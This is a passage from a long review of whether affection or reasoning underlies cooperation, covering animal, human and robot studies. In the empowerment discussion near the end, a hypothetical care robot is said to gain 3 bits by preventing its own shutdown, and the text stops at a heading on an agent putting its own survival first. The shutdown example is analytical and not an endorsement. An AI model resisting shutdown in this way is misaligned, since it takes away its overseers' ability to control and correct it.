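Grooming often goes unreturned in the short run as well. Wei, Qi and colleagues (2012) found in *Market Powers Predict Reciprocal Grooming in Golden Snub-Nosed Monkeys (Rhinopithecus roxellana)* that only about 30% of grooming bouts between males and females were reciprocated. *Intermediate-term emotional bookkeeping is necessary for long-term reciprocal grooming partner preferences* notes that in chimpanzees, long-term grooming predicts reciprocity better than short-term grooming does.

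Weak short-term results count against tit-for-tat and exact counting, but they don't favour emotional bookkeeping over symmetry-based reciprocity, because both predict them. If animals keep track of favours through feelings, one more favour hardly changes a feeling built up over months, just as three days without favours did not wipe out the invented monkey's liking for A. Symmetry-based reciprocity predicts the same pattern because favours between two animals that enjoy each other's company will balance out over a year, whatever happens on a given afternoon.

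### Trust between chimpanzee friends

Engelmann and Herrmann (2016), in *Chimpanzees trust their friends*, tested whether chimpanzees take more risks with a friend. The researchers watched 15 chimpanzees at a Kenyan sanctuary for five months to identify friends and non-friends, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Chimps form friendships based on trust* (2016).

Each chimpanzee then chose between two ropes. The "no-trust" rope brought it a food it did not much like. The "trust" rope sent better food to its partner, who could send part of it back or keep everything. If the returned share is worth twice as much as the no-trust food, trusting is the better choice on average when the partner sends something back more than half the time. The chimpanzees pulled the trust rope significantly more often with friends than with non-friends.

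This does not show that affection moved them, because a chimpanzee that had merely noticed that its friend was generous would make the same choice. In an earlier version of the game, described in *Chimpanzees trust conspecifics to engage in low-cost reciprocity* (Engelmann, Herrmann and Tomasello, 2015), chimpanzees adjusted their trust to how trustworthy the partner was, which also suggests that they pay attention to results. A better test would compare a friend who had stopped repaying with a non-friend who always repaid. Trust in the friend should fall slowly if feelings guide the choice, whereas a chimpanzee that relies on recent results should soon switch to the non-friend.

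### Hormones after grooming and sharing

By measuring hormones, researchers can look for an animal's feelings separately from the favours it does. In 2013 Catherine Crockford and her colleagues reported that wild chimpanzees in Uganda's Budongo Forest had more oxytocin in their urine after grooming with a bond partner than after grooming with another chimpanzee, whether or not the two were related. The same act therefore seems to have a different effect depending on the partner, as we would expect if the animal has a lasting attitude towards that partner.

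A year later Roman Wittig, Crockford and others compared 79 urine samples from 26 chimpanzees in the same forest. Oxytocin was higher after the animals had shared food than after they had fed near each other without sharing. This held for both givers and receivers, whether or not they were already bonded. Sharing may therefore help start a bond as well as maintain one.

But oxytocin in urine is only a rough guide to what happens in the brain, and the body also releases the hormone for reasons unrelated to liking. The measurements also do not show the last step of the theory, which is that the chimpanzees with the largest rise later gave the most in return.

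### Blood sharing in vampire bats

A vampire bat lives on blood and can starve after two or three nights without a meal. A bat that has fed will often regurgitate blood for a hungry companion. Gerald Wilkinson described this in wild bats in 1984, and it became the standard example of reciprocity in animals. However, many of the donations went from mothers to their young.

In 2013 Gerald Carter and Wilkinson published a stricter test. Over two years they isolated 20 captive bats, one at a time, without food and recorded which bats fed each one when it returned to the group. The best predictor of how much one bat gave another was how much it had received from that bat, which mattered 8.5 times as much as kinship. Donors started the feeding more often than recipients did, so the feeding was not simply a response to pestering by hungry bats. Bats that shared blood also groomed each other. As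 with primate grooming, though, the correlation between giving and receiving across pairs could partly reflect mutual attraction.

In a study published in 2020, Carter and others introduced bats that had never met. The strangers groomed each other first, and the grooming increased before any of them gave blood. A bat that starts small loses little if the newcomer gives nothing back. This pattern fits a feeling that builds up gradually, but a bat cautiously testing a stranger would behave in much the same way.

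Carter and Wilkinson also tried to change the bats' state directly by spraying oxytocin into their noses. Treated females groomed others more, and the hormone increased the size of blood donations but not the number of bats that gave blood. This comes closer to a test of cause than the chimpanzee measurements do. But oxytocin may simply make bats more sociable in general, whereas emotional bookkeeping requires a feeling towards the particular bat that helped.

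### Liking or simple learning

A third possible explanation is that an animal learns to associate a certain companion with food or grooming, as a dog associates a lead with a walk, and so approaches that companion more often. It could do this without keeping count of favours or feeling any fondness for the companion.

This is hard to tell apart from emotional bookkeeping because both can follow the same equation. In the invented example, each day's liking was 80% of the previous day's plus the value of any new favour. A learned expectation of reward could be calculated the same way and would predict the same choices. Evers and colleagues concede that LIKE is hard to measure in real animals. If the only evidence that a monkey likes a companion is that she grooms it, then explaining the grooming by the liking is circular.

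If liking is more than another name for learning, it should have other measurable effects. Heart rate and scratching both rise in a monkey under social stress, so researchers could check whether they fall when a favourite partner is near but has nothing to give. They could then use a drug to weaken this calming effect. If the monkey could still identify its best past helper to earn food, but no longer favoured that helper when grooming or sharing, then liking would contribute something that memory alone could not.

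## Helping, trust and punishment in people

The intellect-based account is most plausible for people, who can announce their intentions, agree on a plan and predict what a partner will probably do next month. Michael Tomasello, who has made the most developed case for it, argues that humans cooperate as they do because they can form joint goals, an ability that is part of what he calls shared intentionality. Two people have a joint goal when each wants to do something with the other, each knows that the other wants to, each knows that the other knows this, and so on.

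### The stag hunt

Tomasello, Melis and colleagues (2012), in *Two Key Steps in the Evolution of Human Cooperation*, argue that the prisoner's dilemma is a poor model of most real cooperation. They prefer the stag hunt, in which two hunters are each chasing a hare when they see a stag that neither can catch alone. To hunt the stag, each must let their hare go.

Suppose a hare is worth 1, half a stag is worth 3, and a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. If *p* is the chance that the other hunter joins in, going for the stag is better on average when 3*p* > 1, or *p* > 1/3. If the other hunter does go for the stag, joining in brings 3 and staying with the hare brings only 1, so neither hunter gains by letting the other down. The hunters can therefore cooperate without being kind, but each needs to know what the other will do. Understanding the other hunter should help with that.

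In a version of this game, chimpanzees could leave a poor food for a better one that took two of them to reach. With a partner present, they did so about 90% of the time, almost always without communicating or checking that the partner was coming. Tomasello and colleagues think this optimism suits an animal that usually has little to lose. Humans agree to cooperate beforehand and then treat the agreement as binding. When an adult stops in the middle of a joint game, 18-month-old children try to bring her back, while chimpanzees raised by humans do not. Three-year-olds who want to leave a joint task signal that they are leaving.

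When children could get a reward either alone or with a partner, they mostly chose to work with the partner, whereas chimpanzees mostly chose to work alone. Knowing how to form a joint goal does not explain the children's preference. Tomasello and colleagues suggest that young children find collaboration rewarding in itself.

### Toddlers and chimpanzees that help

Warneken and Tomasello (2006), in *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, tested whether 24 children aged 18 months would help an adult with ten small problems. In one, the adult dropped a marker by accident and tried but failed to reach it. In another, he bumped into a closed cabinet while his hands were full of magazines. Each problem had a control version in which the adult did not need help, for instance because he had thrown the marker down on purpose. A child who simply liked handing things over would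 have done so in both versions.

The children helped more often when the adult needed it in six of the ten problems, and 22 of the 24 helped at least once. They took 5.2 seconds to help on average, and 84% of the helpful acts came before the adult looked at the child or mentioned the problem. The adult never thanked or rewarded them.

Three young chimpanzees faced similar problems with a caretaker they knew well. They fetched objects she was reaching for, but did not reliably help with other problems. Warneken and Tomasello suggest that an outstretched arm makes the goal obvious, whereas a closed cabinet makes it harder to work out. If so, the two species share some willingness to help but differ in how well they see what help is needed, which supports the intellect-based account. But the caretaker had previously rewarded these chimpanzees for handing over things they were already holding,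 so they may have been helping for a reward. Warneken, Hare and colleagues (2007), in *Spontaneous altruism by chimpanzees*, largely removed that worry by finding that semi-free-ranging chimpanzees helped an unfamiliar human whether or not they got a reward, and also helped an unrelated chimpanzee reach food.

Toddlers do not seem to help in order to get rewards. According to the review *The roots of human altruism* (2009), giving them something for helping makes them less inclined to help, whereas it should make them more inclined if rewards were their motive.

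### Sharing after joint work

In Hamann, Warneken and colleagues (2011), *Collaboration encourages equal sharing in children but not in chimpanzees*, pairs of three-year-olds pulled ropes to bring four marbles within reach, always three for one child and one for the other. The child with three shared equally in 75% of pairs that had pulled together, but in only 25% of pairs that had pulled separate ropes. The children knew that no marbles were left for another round, so those who shared were not trying to keep a partner.

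Chimpanzees showed no such difference. In one version, the lucky ape could tip a piece of food towards itself or its partner, and it took the food 98% of the time. When the lucky ape could not get the food itself, it passed the food on in 17% of trials, and again working together made no clear difference. The children shared toys while the chimpanzees shared food, which could explain why the two species behaved differently. Hamann answered this objection in National Geographic's *Children share when they work together, chimps do not*, pointing out that children in a related experiment shared food and toys alike, and that they eagerly kept the marbles when they had not worked together.

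The children evidently notice how they got the marbles. They may have understood that working together gives both partners a claim to the marbles, or two minutes of pulling together may have made them like each other more, as tolerance led to tolerance in de Waal's capuchins. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because nobody measured how the children felt about their partners.

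### What a toddler's pupils can show

In *Young Children Are Intrinsically Motivated to See Others Helped*, Hepach, Vaish and Tomasello (2012) tried to measure the feeling through pupil size, since pupils widen when a person is aroused. The researchers showed 36 two-year-olds an adult who dropped the last can for a tower or the crayon he was drawing with, and then took each child to him. One group could help. Parents held back the other children, who saw either nobody help or another adult help. A camera measured the children's pupils before and after this, while they looked at the same picture of coloured bubbles.

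| What the child experienced | Average increase in pupil size |
|---|---|
| Child free to help | 4% |
| Another adult helped | 4% |
| Nobody helped | 11% |

Children calmed down as much when somebody else helped the adult as when they helped the adult themselves. Hepach and colleagues conclude that the children cared about the adult's need and not about their own role, since children who wanted credit for helping should have stayed aroused when somebody else stepped in.

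Pletti, Scheel and Paulus (2017), in *Intrinsic Altruism or Social Motivation*, think this goes too far. Pupils also widen with attention, surprise and the effort of remembering. A child who wanted to join in the adult's game, or to see the tower finished, could produce the same three numbers. A later experiment in *Young Children Want to See Others Get the Help They Need* (Hepach, Vaish and colleagues, 2016) found that the most aroused children were the quickest to help. But Pletti and colleagues point out that half of the 12 objects on the floor were useless to the adult, and that arousal predicted speed even in children who picked up a useless one. In a third experiment, children who believed they had spilt water on an adult's things stayed aroused if someone else handed her the towel, so their own part in helping evidently mattered there.

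The 2016 work is evidence against the idea that children simply like order, because their pupils widened when one adult responded wrongly to another's need, but not in a comparison without people. Tan and Hamlin (2024), in *Toddlers' affective responses to sociomoral scenes*, found that toddlers frowned more at someone who hindered another, yet their pupils were smaller afterwards than when they had watched someone help. If an unmet need reliably widened the pupils, they should have been larger after the hindering. The pupil measurements therefore show that something about these scenes arouses toddlers, but not whether it is concern or a wish to take part. Pletti and colleagues sensibly suggest letting children play with the adult without helping him, to see whether that calms them as much as helping does.

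### Needing one's partners

Tomasello's interdependence hypothesis holds that joint goals evolved because early humans came to rely on food they could get only by working together, first by scavenging large carcasses and later by hunting and gathering in small groups. People who hogged the food or let others down would have had trouble finding partners, and those whose partners starved would soon have gone hungry themselves.

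Tomasello and colleagues borrow a formula from the biologist Gilbert Roberts. Helping a partner pays when

*sB* > *C*,

where *C* is the cost to the helper, *B* is the benefit and *s* is the helper's stake in that partner, or how much it matters to her that he is alive, well and ready to work. If a partner's survival would bring her 1.3 extra offspring, for example, it pays to give up 1.2 to save him. He does not have to return the favour, since she gains when he joins the next hunt for his own sake. She would still do best if somebody else saved him, and Tomasello and colleagues admit that the formula does not remove this temptation.

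The formula counts offspring and doesn't specify a motive. People might help because they estimate *s*, or because they have become fond of those they work with. Toddlers who help a stranger within five seconds are probably not estimating anything. Tomasello now allows need an even earlier role. *The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation* (Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera, 2017) combines the hypothesis with the view that human social skills began with infants soliciting care from several adults. *Precís of a natural history of human morality* (Tomasello, 2018) describes morality as putting "we" above "me", an attitude that grows out of depending on one another. In the strongest version of the intellect-based account, then, understanding coordinates people who already have reasons to care about each other.

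### Why guilt and anger can pay

The economist Robert Frank asked what emotions could add for people who already reason well. He built on Thomas Schelling's idea of commitment, which means giving up some of one's freedom to change what others do. A general who burns the bridges behind his army can no longer retreat, so the enemy has to believe he will fight. In his 1988 book *Passions Within Reason*, Frank argued that emotions commit people in this way because people moved by emotion do not recalculate when the time comes to act.

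One of his examples is a cook and a manager who are thinking of opening a restaurant. Each can cheat without the other finding out, the cook by taking kickbacks from suppliers and the manager by skimming the till. Each earns 2 working alone, and the table shows what a partner in the restaurant earns. All the numbers are invented.

| | Partner is honest | Partner cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest** | 4 | 0 |
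| **Cheats** | 6 | 1 |

If both care only about money, both will cheat and earn 1 each. Expecting this, they stay on their own and earn 2 each. Suppose instead that both would feel a guilt as unpleasant as losing 3. Cheating an honest partner is then worth 3, which is less than the 4 from honesty, and cheating a partner who cheats is worth −2, which is less than the 0 from honesty. Both therefore stay honest and earn 4 each. Guilt doubles their incomes without changing how much money any choice brings in. It would be useless if the manager could switch it off once the restaurant had opened.

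It would also be useless if nobody could detect it. An honest person who goes into business with someone who has a chance *q* of being honest earns 4*q* on average, so the venture beats working alone only if *q* is above 1/2. Suppose that 30% of people are honest, that 80% of them have an open, trustworthy manner, and that 20% of cheats can fake it. Then a person with that manner is honest with probability

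0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.63,

and the restaurant opens. If 60% of cheats learn to fake the manner, the probability falls to 0.36 and the restaurant doesn't open, although honest people are as common and as honest as before. The signal has to be hard to produce without the feeling. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, gives blushing as an example. A blush may expose a lie and embarrass the liar, but where trust matters it helps to be a known blusher.

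Not everyone would become honest, either. With these payoffs, once more than half of people were honest, accepting a partner without looking closely would bring a gain on average, and cheats could exploit people who did this.

Anger can make threats credible, just as guilt can make promises credible. In another of Frank's examples, a thief considers stealing a $200 briefcase from a man who would lose $300 in earnings by going to court. The thief is safe if the owner only considers costs, but has reason to leave the briefcase alone if the owner is known to lose his temper. This commitment can go badly wrong when the threat fails to deter and someone has to carry it out. According to Prospect, Frank opened his book with a massacre in the feud between two American families, the Hatfields and the McCoys, which led only to more revenge.

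*Emotions as strategic signals* objects that Frank's theory rests on a discredited idea from game theory, that a rational player in a prisoner's dilemma can simply choose to be bound. The restaurant example avoids this problem, but once guilt counts among the payoffs, cheating is no longer the better choice and the partners are not in a prisoner's dilemma. Frank therefore explains how people might escape the dilemma, but not how they could cooperate within it. Biologists were slow to take up his argument. A modeller writing for Cambridge University Press acknowledges that most work on the evolution of cooperation passed over it, perhaps because prisoner's dilemmas are simpler to model.

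### Smiles and scowls in the laboratory

Reed and DeScioli (2017) describe two of their own tests in *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor*. In the first, strangers talked before playing a prisoner's dilemma. Those who smiled more were more likely to cooperate, as Frank would expect. But posed smiles predicted cooperation just as well as genuine ones, and people who received smiles were not reliably more cooperative.

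The second test used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. In this version, the responder first sent a short video with a demand. When she demanded 70% of a dollar, proposers offered more if she looked angry than if her face was neutral. When she demanded half, which they would have believed anyway, anger made no difference. So anger seems to make a doubtful threat believable. However, the responder was an actress, so her success shows both that people trust an angry face and that someone with training can exploit this trust, while Frank's theory depends on such faking being rare.

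### Paying to punish

In 2002 the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published an experiment in which 240 students played for money in groups of four. Each student got 20 units per round and could keep them or invest them in a common project. Every invested unit paid 0.4 to each member, so the group received 1.6 in total but the investor got back only 0.4. If all four invested everything, each ended the round with 32 units, but a student who kept everything while the others invested everything ended with 44.

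In half of the rounds, students could then punish one another by paying 1 unit to take 3 from someone else. The groups changed after every round and no two students ever met again, so a punisher could not expect to gain from the punished student's better behaviour later.

About 84% of participants still punished someone at least once in six rounds. People who had invested more than average imposed about three quarters of the punishment, on people who had invested less. Punishment also increased investment. In the last round with punishment, 39% invested everything, while in the last round without it, 59% invested nothing.

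Fehr and Gächter attributed this to anger. They asked the students to imagine meeting someone who had invested 2 units when the others had invested between 14 and 18, and 47% rated their anger at 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale. Anger at an imaginary cheat is weak evidence about a real decision. Massen and colleagues cite better evidence from later games, in which players' anger partly explained how much they paid to punish, and players whom the experimenters had made angry beforehand punished more. Making players angry is the reverse of a removal experiment, because it adds the emotion without changing the facts of the game.

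Anger does not always serve cooperation. In 2008 Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter reported on a similar game played in 16 cities around the world. In some, including Athens and Muscat, players often punished people who had invested more than they themselves had invested.

### Rejected offers and damage to the front of the brain

A responder in the ultimatum game who wanted only money would accept any offer above zero, but people reject roughly half of offers below about a fifth of the total. In 2003 Alan Sanfey and his colleagues found that people were more likely to accept the same low offer when it came from a computer, so their decision depends on who made the offer as well as on its size.

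Economists often describe such choices with a formula by Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. A person values an outcome at

*own money* − *α* × *amount behind the other* − *β* × *amount ahead of the other*.

*α* stands for envy or resentment and *β* for guilt. Someone offered $2 out of $10 would be $6 behind, so accepting is worth 2 − 6*α*, and rejecting is better when *α* is above 1/3. When someone who is ahead gives away $1, the gap shrinks by $2, so giving is worthwhile when *β* is above 1/2.

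The ventromedial prefrontal cortex lies low in the front of the brain, near the midline. People with damage there often keep their intelligence but show blunted emotions and poor judgement in daily life. In 2007 Michael Koenigs and Daniel Tranel found that these people rejected more bad offers in the ultimatum game than people without the damage. This is the opposite of what we would expect if anger drives rejection and the damage blunts anger.

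The evidence on guilt fits the emotional account. In 2009 Ian Krajbich and his colleagues tested six such patients on several games. In a dictator game, where one player decides how much to give, the patients gave less than healthy people. They also returned less money to people who had trusted them. Fitting the formula to all the games gave an unusually low value for guilt. Yet the patients expected the same of other players as everyone else did. This is the closest the human evidence comes to removing an emotion while leaving understanding intact, and the result was less fair behavior.

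The rejected offers need another explanation. Koenigs and Tranel thought that the patients could not control their anger. In 2009, Laura Moretti and her colleagues found that the patients rejected unfair offers more often than other people only when the money was an abstract sum payable later. When the cash was in front of them, they accepted as often as others did. The damaged region may therefore help people to take account of things that are not present, such as money due next week or the guilt they would feel after keeping too much. If the damage weakens this ability, a patient would have less reason to accept an insulting offer and less reason to share.

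### Damage to the amygdala

Urbach-Wiethe disease, a rare inherited illness, can destroy the basolateral amygdala, a part of the brain involved in fear and in learning what to expect from others. In 2013 Jack van Honk and his colleagues had a few people with this damage play a trust game. An investor sends a stranger any part of a sum of money, the experimenter multiplies it, and the stranger decides how much to send back. As investors, the patients sent nearly twice as much as healthy people did. They did not expect larger returns or find faces more trustworthy, and they took no unusual risks when gambling without a partner.

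The damage seems to disrupt how people match their generosity to their partner, which can look like too much trust in one game and too little kindness in another. In a 2019 experiment from the same research group, people with the damage played repeatedly with one partner who repaid them and another who did not, and they failed to adjust their investments accordingly. In 2025 Tobias Kalenscher, van Honk and others reported that such patients were as generous as other people to close friends but less generous than most to those they were less close to. These findings make it less likely that people are naturally generous and that fear holds back their trust.

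These lesions have mixed effects on cooperation because different emotions affect it differently. Guilt supports sharing, anger supports both fair dealing and spite, and wariness protects cooperators from exploitation. Each region is also involved in more than one of these emotions, and most of the experiments had six or fewer patients.

### Oxytocin sprays

Two popular claims seemed to offer more direct evidence that feeling makes people cooperate while calculation makes them selfish. One was that the hormone oxytocin increases trust. In 2005 Michael Kosfeld, Fehr and their colleagues sprayed either oxytocin or a placebo into men's noses and had them play a trust game. Of the 29 investors who got oxytocin, 45% entrusted all their money in the game to a stranger, compared with 21% of the 29 who got the placebo. Oxytocin made no difference when a random device replaced the stranger, so it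 did not just make the men more willing to take risks.

The result became famous but proved hard to repeat. In 2015 Gideon Nave, Colin Camerer and Michael McCullough pooled the attempts to reproduce it and found no reliable effect. In 2020 a team led by Carolyn Declerck, which included Fehr, published a replication with 677 participants, having registered the design and analysis in advance. Oxytocin did not increase trust. There was a hint of an effect among people who were not very trusting to begin with and had no contact with their partner, but the researchers found it by looking through the data afterwards, so it needs its own test.

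Medical trials have also been discouraging. In 2021 Linmarie Sikich and her colleagues reported that months of daily oxytocin spray did not improve the social behaviour of autistic children and adolescents any more than a placebo. The 2005 experiment no longer supports the emotional account, but the body's own oxytocin may still play a part in human attachment. It is unclear how much of a nasal spray reaches the brain, and handing money once to an anonymous stranger is an odd test of a hormone that in voles affects ties to known companions.

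### Fast and slow decisions

In 2012, David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported that people who had to decide within ten seconds gave more to a common project than people who had to wait at least that long. They suggested that cooperation is most people's first impulse and that reflection makes them greedier.

In 2017, 21 laboratories repeated the key experiment. People under time pressure gave 0.37 percentage points less than the others, a negligible difference. The earlier effect probably came from leaving out participants who broke the time limits, as the original analysis had done. About two thirds of the people under time pressure missed the deadline. When the researchers left out everyone who broke the limits, the quick group again looked more generous, by about 10 percentage points. But this comparison was not fair, because people who can read the instructions and answer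 within ten seconds may differ from slower people in other ways, such as how well they understand the game.

A 2020 analysis by Amanda Kvarven and her colleagues pooled 82 experiments with over 29,000 participants. It found that intuition slightly increased cooperation, but this effect came entirely from six experiments that had told people to rely on emotion when deciding. Without those six, hurrying or distracting people had no detectable effect. Speed and emotion are different, since a person can quickly follow a selfish habit, or slowly decide to give because she keeps thinking about someone in trouble. The six experiments only weakly support the idea that emotion increases cooperation, though, because people told to follow their feelings may guess what the experimenter hopes to see.

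### Psychopathy

People with psychopathy tend to be callous, manipulative and impulsive, and to feel little guilt. The popular picture of the charming swindler suggests that they understand others well and exploit them anyway. If so, they would show that people can understand others and still fail to cooperate.

There is fair evidence that people with psychopathic traits cooperate less, but the findings are not uniform. In 2007, James Rilling and his colleagues had 30 volunteers play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, and those with more psychopathic traits defected more often. In 2010, Koenigs and two colleagues found that psychopathic prison inmates with little anxiety gave less in the dictator game and rejected more unfair offers in the ultimatum game, much like patients with ventromedial damage. In the same year, though, Takahiro Osumi and Hideki Ohira found that students with strong psychopathic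 traits accepted more unfair offers than other students. Inmates and students also differ in other ways, such as impulsiveness and drug use, and either could affect how someone plays.

The claim that psychopathic people understand others normally has also become harder to defend. In 2018 Lindsay Drayton, Laurie Santos and Arielle Baskin-Sommers tested 106 male inmates on a task in which most people cannot help noticing what another person sees, even when it slows them down. Men who were more psychopathic did this less, but they could take the other person's view normally when the task required it. They seem able to take another person's view but don't do so unless they have a reason.

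Affective empathy shows a similar pattern. In 2013 Harma Meffert and her colleagues scanned 18 offenders with psychopathy while they watched films of hands caressing, hurting or rejecting each other. Brain areas that are active when a person has such experiences himself responded less in the offenders than in other men. When the researchers asked the offenders to try to feel what the people in the films felt, most of the difference disappeared. In psychopathy, both sharing and understanding other people's emotions therefore seem to depend on whether the person makes an effort, so the disorder does not simply remove emotion and leave understanding intact. The six patients from the 2009 study are better evidence that a person can predict others normally and still treat them less fairly, because brain damage had changed them as adults and the study showed that their expectations of other players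 were normal.

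## Robots and agents with needs of their own

Since the late 1990s, several researchers have built robots and simulated agents that need stimulation, comfort or company. An engineer can remove a need from a machine more cleanly than any drug or injury can remove one from an animal.

### Kismet

Cynthia Breazeal built Kismet, a robot head with movable ears, eyebrows, eyelids and lips, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Regulating Human-Robot Interaction using “emotions”, “drives” and facial expressions* (1998), she modeled the robot on a human infant, which cannot meet its own needs but can show its mother that something is wrong.

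Each of Kismet's drives was a number with an acceptable range around a set point. Without stimulation the number drifted out of the range on one side, and too much stimulation pushed it out on the other. Fatigue worked differently, building up for as long as the robot was awake. The 1998 version had four drives, but Breazeal (2003), in *Emotion and sociable humanoid robots*, lists only three:

| Drive | Too little stimulation | Too much stimulation | What restored it |
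|---|---|---|---|
| Social | Lonely, seeks faces | Asocial, avoids faces | A person who moves gently |
| Stimulation | Bored | Overwhelmed | A toy that moves gently |
| Fatigue | – | Exhausted | Sleep |

The robot's drives changed its facial expression through its emotions. Each emotion was a unit that multiplied its inputs by fixed weights, added the results and a constant, and produced an expression if the total passed a threshold. As an invented example, suppose the total for sadness is twice the robot's loneliness, plus 1, minus 5 if a face is in view, and the threshold is 10. At a loneliness of 6 with no face in view, the total is 13 and the robot looks sad. If a face appears, the total drops to 8 and the robot stops looking sad. Breazeal used the constant to set the robot's temperament. With a constant of 4 instead of 1, this robot would already look sad at a loneliness of 4.

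In *Early experiments using motivations to regulate human-robot interaction*, Breazeal tested whether the robot Kismet could control how intensely a person played with it. Kismet looked interested and happy when a face moved slowly in front of it. When the face moved too fast, Kismet looked disgusted and then angry, which signaled to the person to slow down.

Breazeal and Lijin Aryananda later asked five women to praise, scold, soothe and call Kismet, which could recognise these from their tone of voice. When Kismet recognised a scolding, it lowered its head and looked sad, and several of the women said they felt guilty or terrible. A sad face might have had this effect even if no drive had produced it. A fair test would compare Kismet with a robot that made the same faces at random.

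### Robots that call for comfort

Bowlby described how children explore until something alarms them and then return to their mother. Antoine Hiolle, Lola Cañamero and their colleagues built robots that follow this pattern. In a 2012 study, they put a Sony robot dog on a children's play mat. Its arousal rose when it met too many new things at once, and when its arousal was high, it stopped exploring and called for attention. A person could calm it by stroking its back or coming into view. Otherwise, it had to wait for its arousal to fall before moving on. In the first experiment, the caregiver's choices strongly influenced what the robot learned about the mat.

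The team then let adults look after two versions of the robot, a "needy" one that called often and an "independent" one that rarely called. People comforted the needy robot more and liked it better. In 2014 the researchers made the robot adjust how readily it called based on how the caregiver responded.

These robots explored from a safe base, as Harlow's monkeys did with the cloth mother, but they were not attached in the full sense. Their touch sensors could not distinguish between people, so a stranger's touch would have calmed them equally well.

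### Hormone-like effects between bonded agents

In the simulations in *The Long-Term Efficacy of “Social Buffering” in Artificial Social Agents* (Khan and Cañamero, 2022), it matters which partners an agent has. Six agents of different rank live in a small world with up to four sources of food. Each needs energy and touch, and dies if its energy runs out. The researchers chose which three of the six share a bond. A bond's strength can change, but no agent can form a new one.

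A variable named after the stress hormone cortisol rises when an agent's needs go unmet or when food and company are hard to find. If it passes the agent's stress tolerance, the agent may attack others instead of grooming them. A second variable, named after oxytocin, rises in both agents after grooming. In one version it only makes an agent value its bonded partners more. In another it also changes stress tolerance:

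*tolerance* = 0.5 × (0.5 + *oxytocin*).

Oxytocin ranges from 0 to 1, which gives bonded agents a tolerance between 0.25 and 0.75. Unbonded agents' tolerance stays at 0.5, so a bonded agent that nobody grooms becomes more irritable than an unbonded one.

Khan and Cañamero ran each condition 20 times for up to 15,000 steps. The table shows how well, on average, bonded agents met their two needs, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

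| Food supply | Oxytocin affects only the value of partners | Oxytocin also affects tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.69–0.71 | 0.82–0.85 |
| Changes gradually | 0.62–0.63 | 0.81–0.84 |
| Changes suddenly | 0.58–0.61 | 0.73–0.80 |

Agents with both effects also lived 20 to 75% longer than agents with only one. On the measure in the table, agents with only the first effect did no better than agents with neither. Khan and Cañamero explain that grooming while food is plentiful raises tolerance before the shortage begins, so the agents keep grooming when they would otherwise start fighting. Among agents with both effects, those that groomed their partners more in the first 2,000 steps tended to live longer, although a lucky start near food could explain both the extra grooming and the longer life.

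Agents with bonds still attacked each other. When the three lowest-ranking agents shared bonds, they attacked only one another. Khan and Cañamero also suggest that oxytocin may promote friendly behaviour in animals without help from the brain's reward system, because their agents have no such system. But this only shows that a program can produce friendly behaviour without one.

### Vulnerable bodies

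When nobody played with Kismet, its loneliness rose, but its cameras and motors worked as well as before. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) argue that a machine needs more at stake before it can care about what it does. In living things, they say, feelings express how well the body is keeping itself alive, and so make some events good for the animal and others bad. A robot that people keep powered and repaired has no use for such signals. They therefore propose building robots from soft materials full of sensors, so that a robot could detect a cut in its skin and act to repair it.

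Man and Damasio propose this idea but report no experiment. A later paper, *Need is All You Need* (2022), tested a small part of it with neural networks that sorted pictures of digits or clothes. Each answer improved or impaired the network's own ability to learn. When the experimenters kept changing which label went with which picture, these networks adapted better than ordinary ones, most clearly when the changes came fastest. Evidently, a program can adapt better when its answers affect its own ability to learn. But the networks had no bodies, and the results don't show whether anything mattered to them.

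### From staying alive to caring for others

Damasio also co-wrote *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025), which extends the argument to caring for others. The paper starts from an agent that is part of its world, can be damaged by it, and will break down for good unless it keeps acting. To last, such an agent should seek empowerment, which means influence over a wide range of possible futures. Other agents can widen or narrow that range, so the agent benefits from keeping them healthy and able to act. Partners that respond reliably may come to count as part of the agent's self.

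When every action has one certain result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states an agent can reach. Suppose a care robot can reach eight states with its owner's help and four without it. Its empowerment is 3 bits with the owner and 2 without, so keeping the owner well is worth 1 bit. But if a repair company offers the same help, the owner adds nothing to the robot's empowerment. Switching the robot off leaves it with only one reachable state, or 0 bits, so preventing shutdown is worth 3 bits to a robot that has this help.

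The paper reports no experiment of its own. It cites a simulation in which an agent gave up some of its freedom so that a "pet" could move about more. Nobody had told the agent to value the pet, but it was built to seek variety, and its designers had counted the pet's states among those it could vary. The paper also cites simulated agents that could see a partner's need but did not help until the designers made that need part of the agents' own drive. This evidence counts against the idea that vulnerability and understanding are enough to produce care.

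### The "artificial id"

In the preprint *Artificial Id* (September 2026), Shkolnikov asks whether useful direction can arise in something too simple to reason. The "id", a term taken from Freud, would determine what an AI system keeps pursuing, and a language model would work out how to pursue it.

The experiment simulates a body moving about a dish that contains food. A tiny controller with at most twenty adjustable parameters and a weak built-in push towards a rough estimate of the food's location jointly steer the body. Each controller has a limited lifetime, which runs down twenty times more slowly near food. When it expires, a slightly altered copy of a surviving controller takes over the body. The controller gets no reward and no information about its remaining lifetime, but controllers that stay near food last longer and leave more copies. Shkolnikov ran 2,048 lineages at once and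 repeated each run with three random seeds.

In the first world, selection produced controllers that pushed backward almost constantly, although Shkolnikov had expected them to learn to steer by their sensors. The backward push kept the body too slow to turn and, combined with the built-in push, made it settle just inside the food zone. A sensor-based controller that he wrote by hand did better, but selection did not produce that solution.

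In the second world the rough estimate was out of date, so a constant push no longer worked well. The best constant push kept the body near food 40.5% of the time, compared with 67.4% for the handwritten controller and 68.4%, 74.0% and 85.6% for the selected controllers in the three runs. Shkolnikov then swapped the left and right food signals. Controllers that could no longer change fell below 1%, while those that could still evolve recovered to above 40.5% in all three runs.

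The thousands of lineages in a run share the same world and starting conditions, so they are not independent samples, and the sample size is three runs per condition. The experiment contains no drive in the strict sense, because the controller never detects that its time is running out. Selection simply favoured whatever kept the body near food. The experiment did not test attachment, because the dish contains no companion. It also did not connect a drive to a language model, which Shkolnikov only proposes.

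### Putting its own survival first

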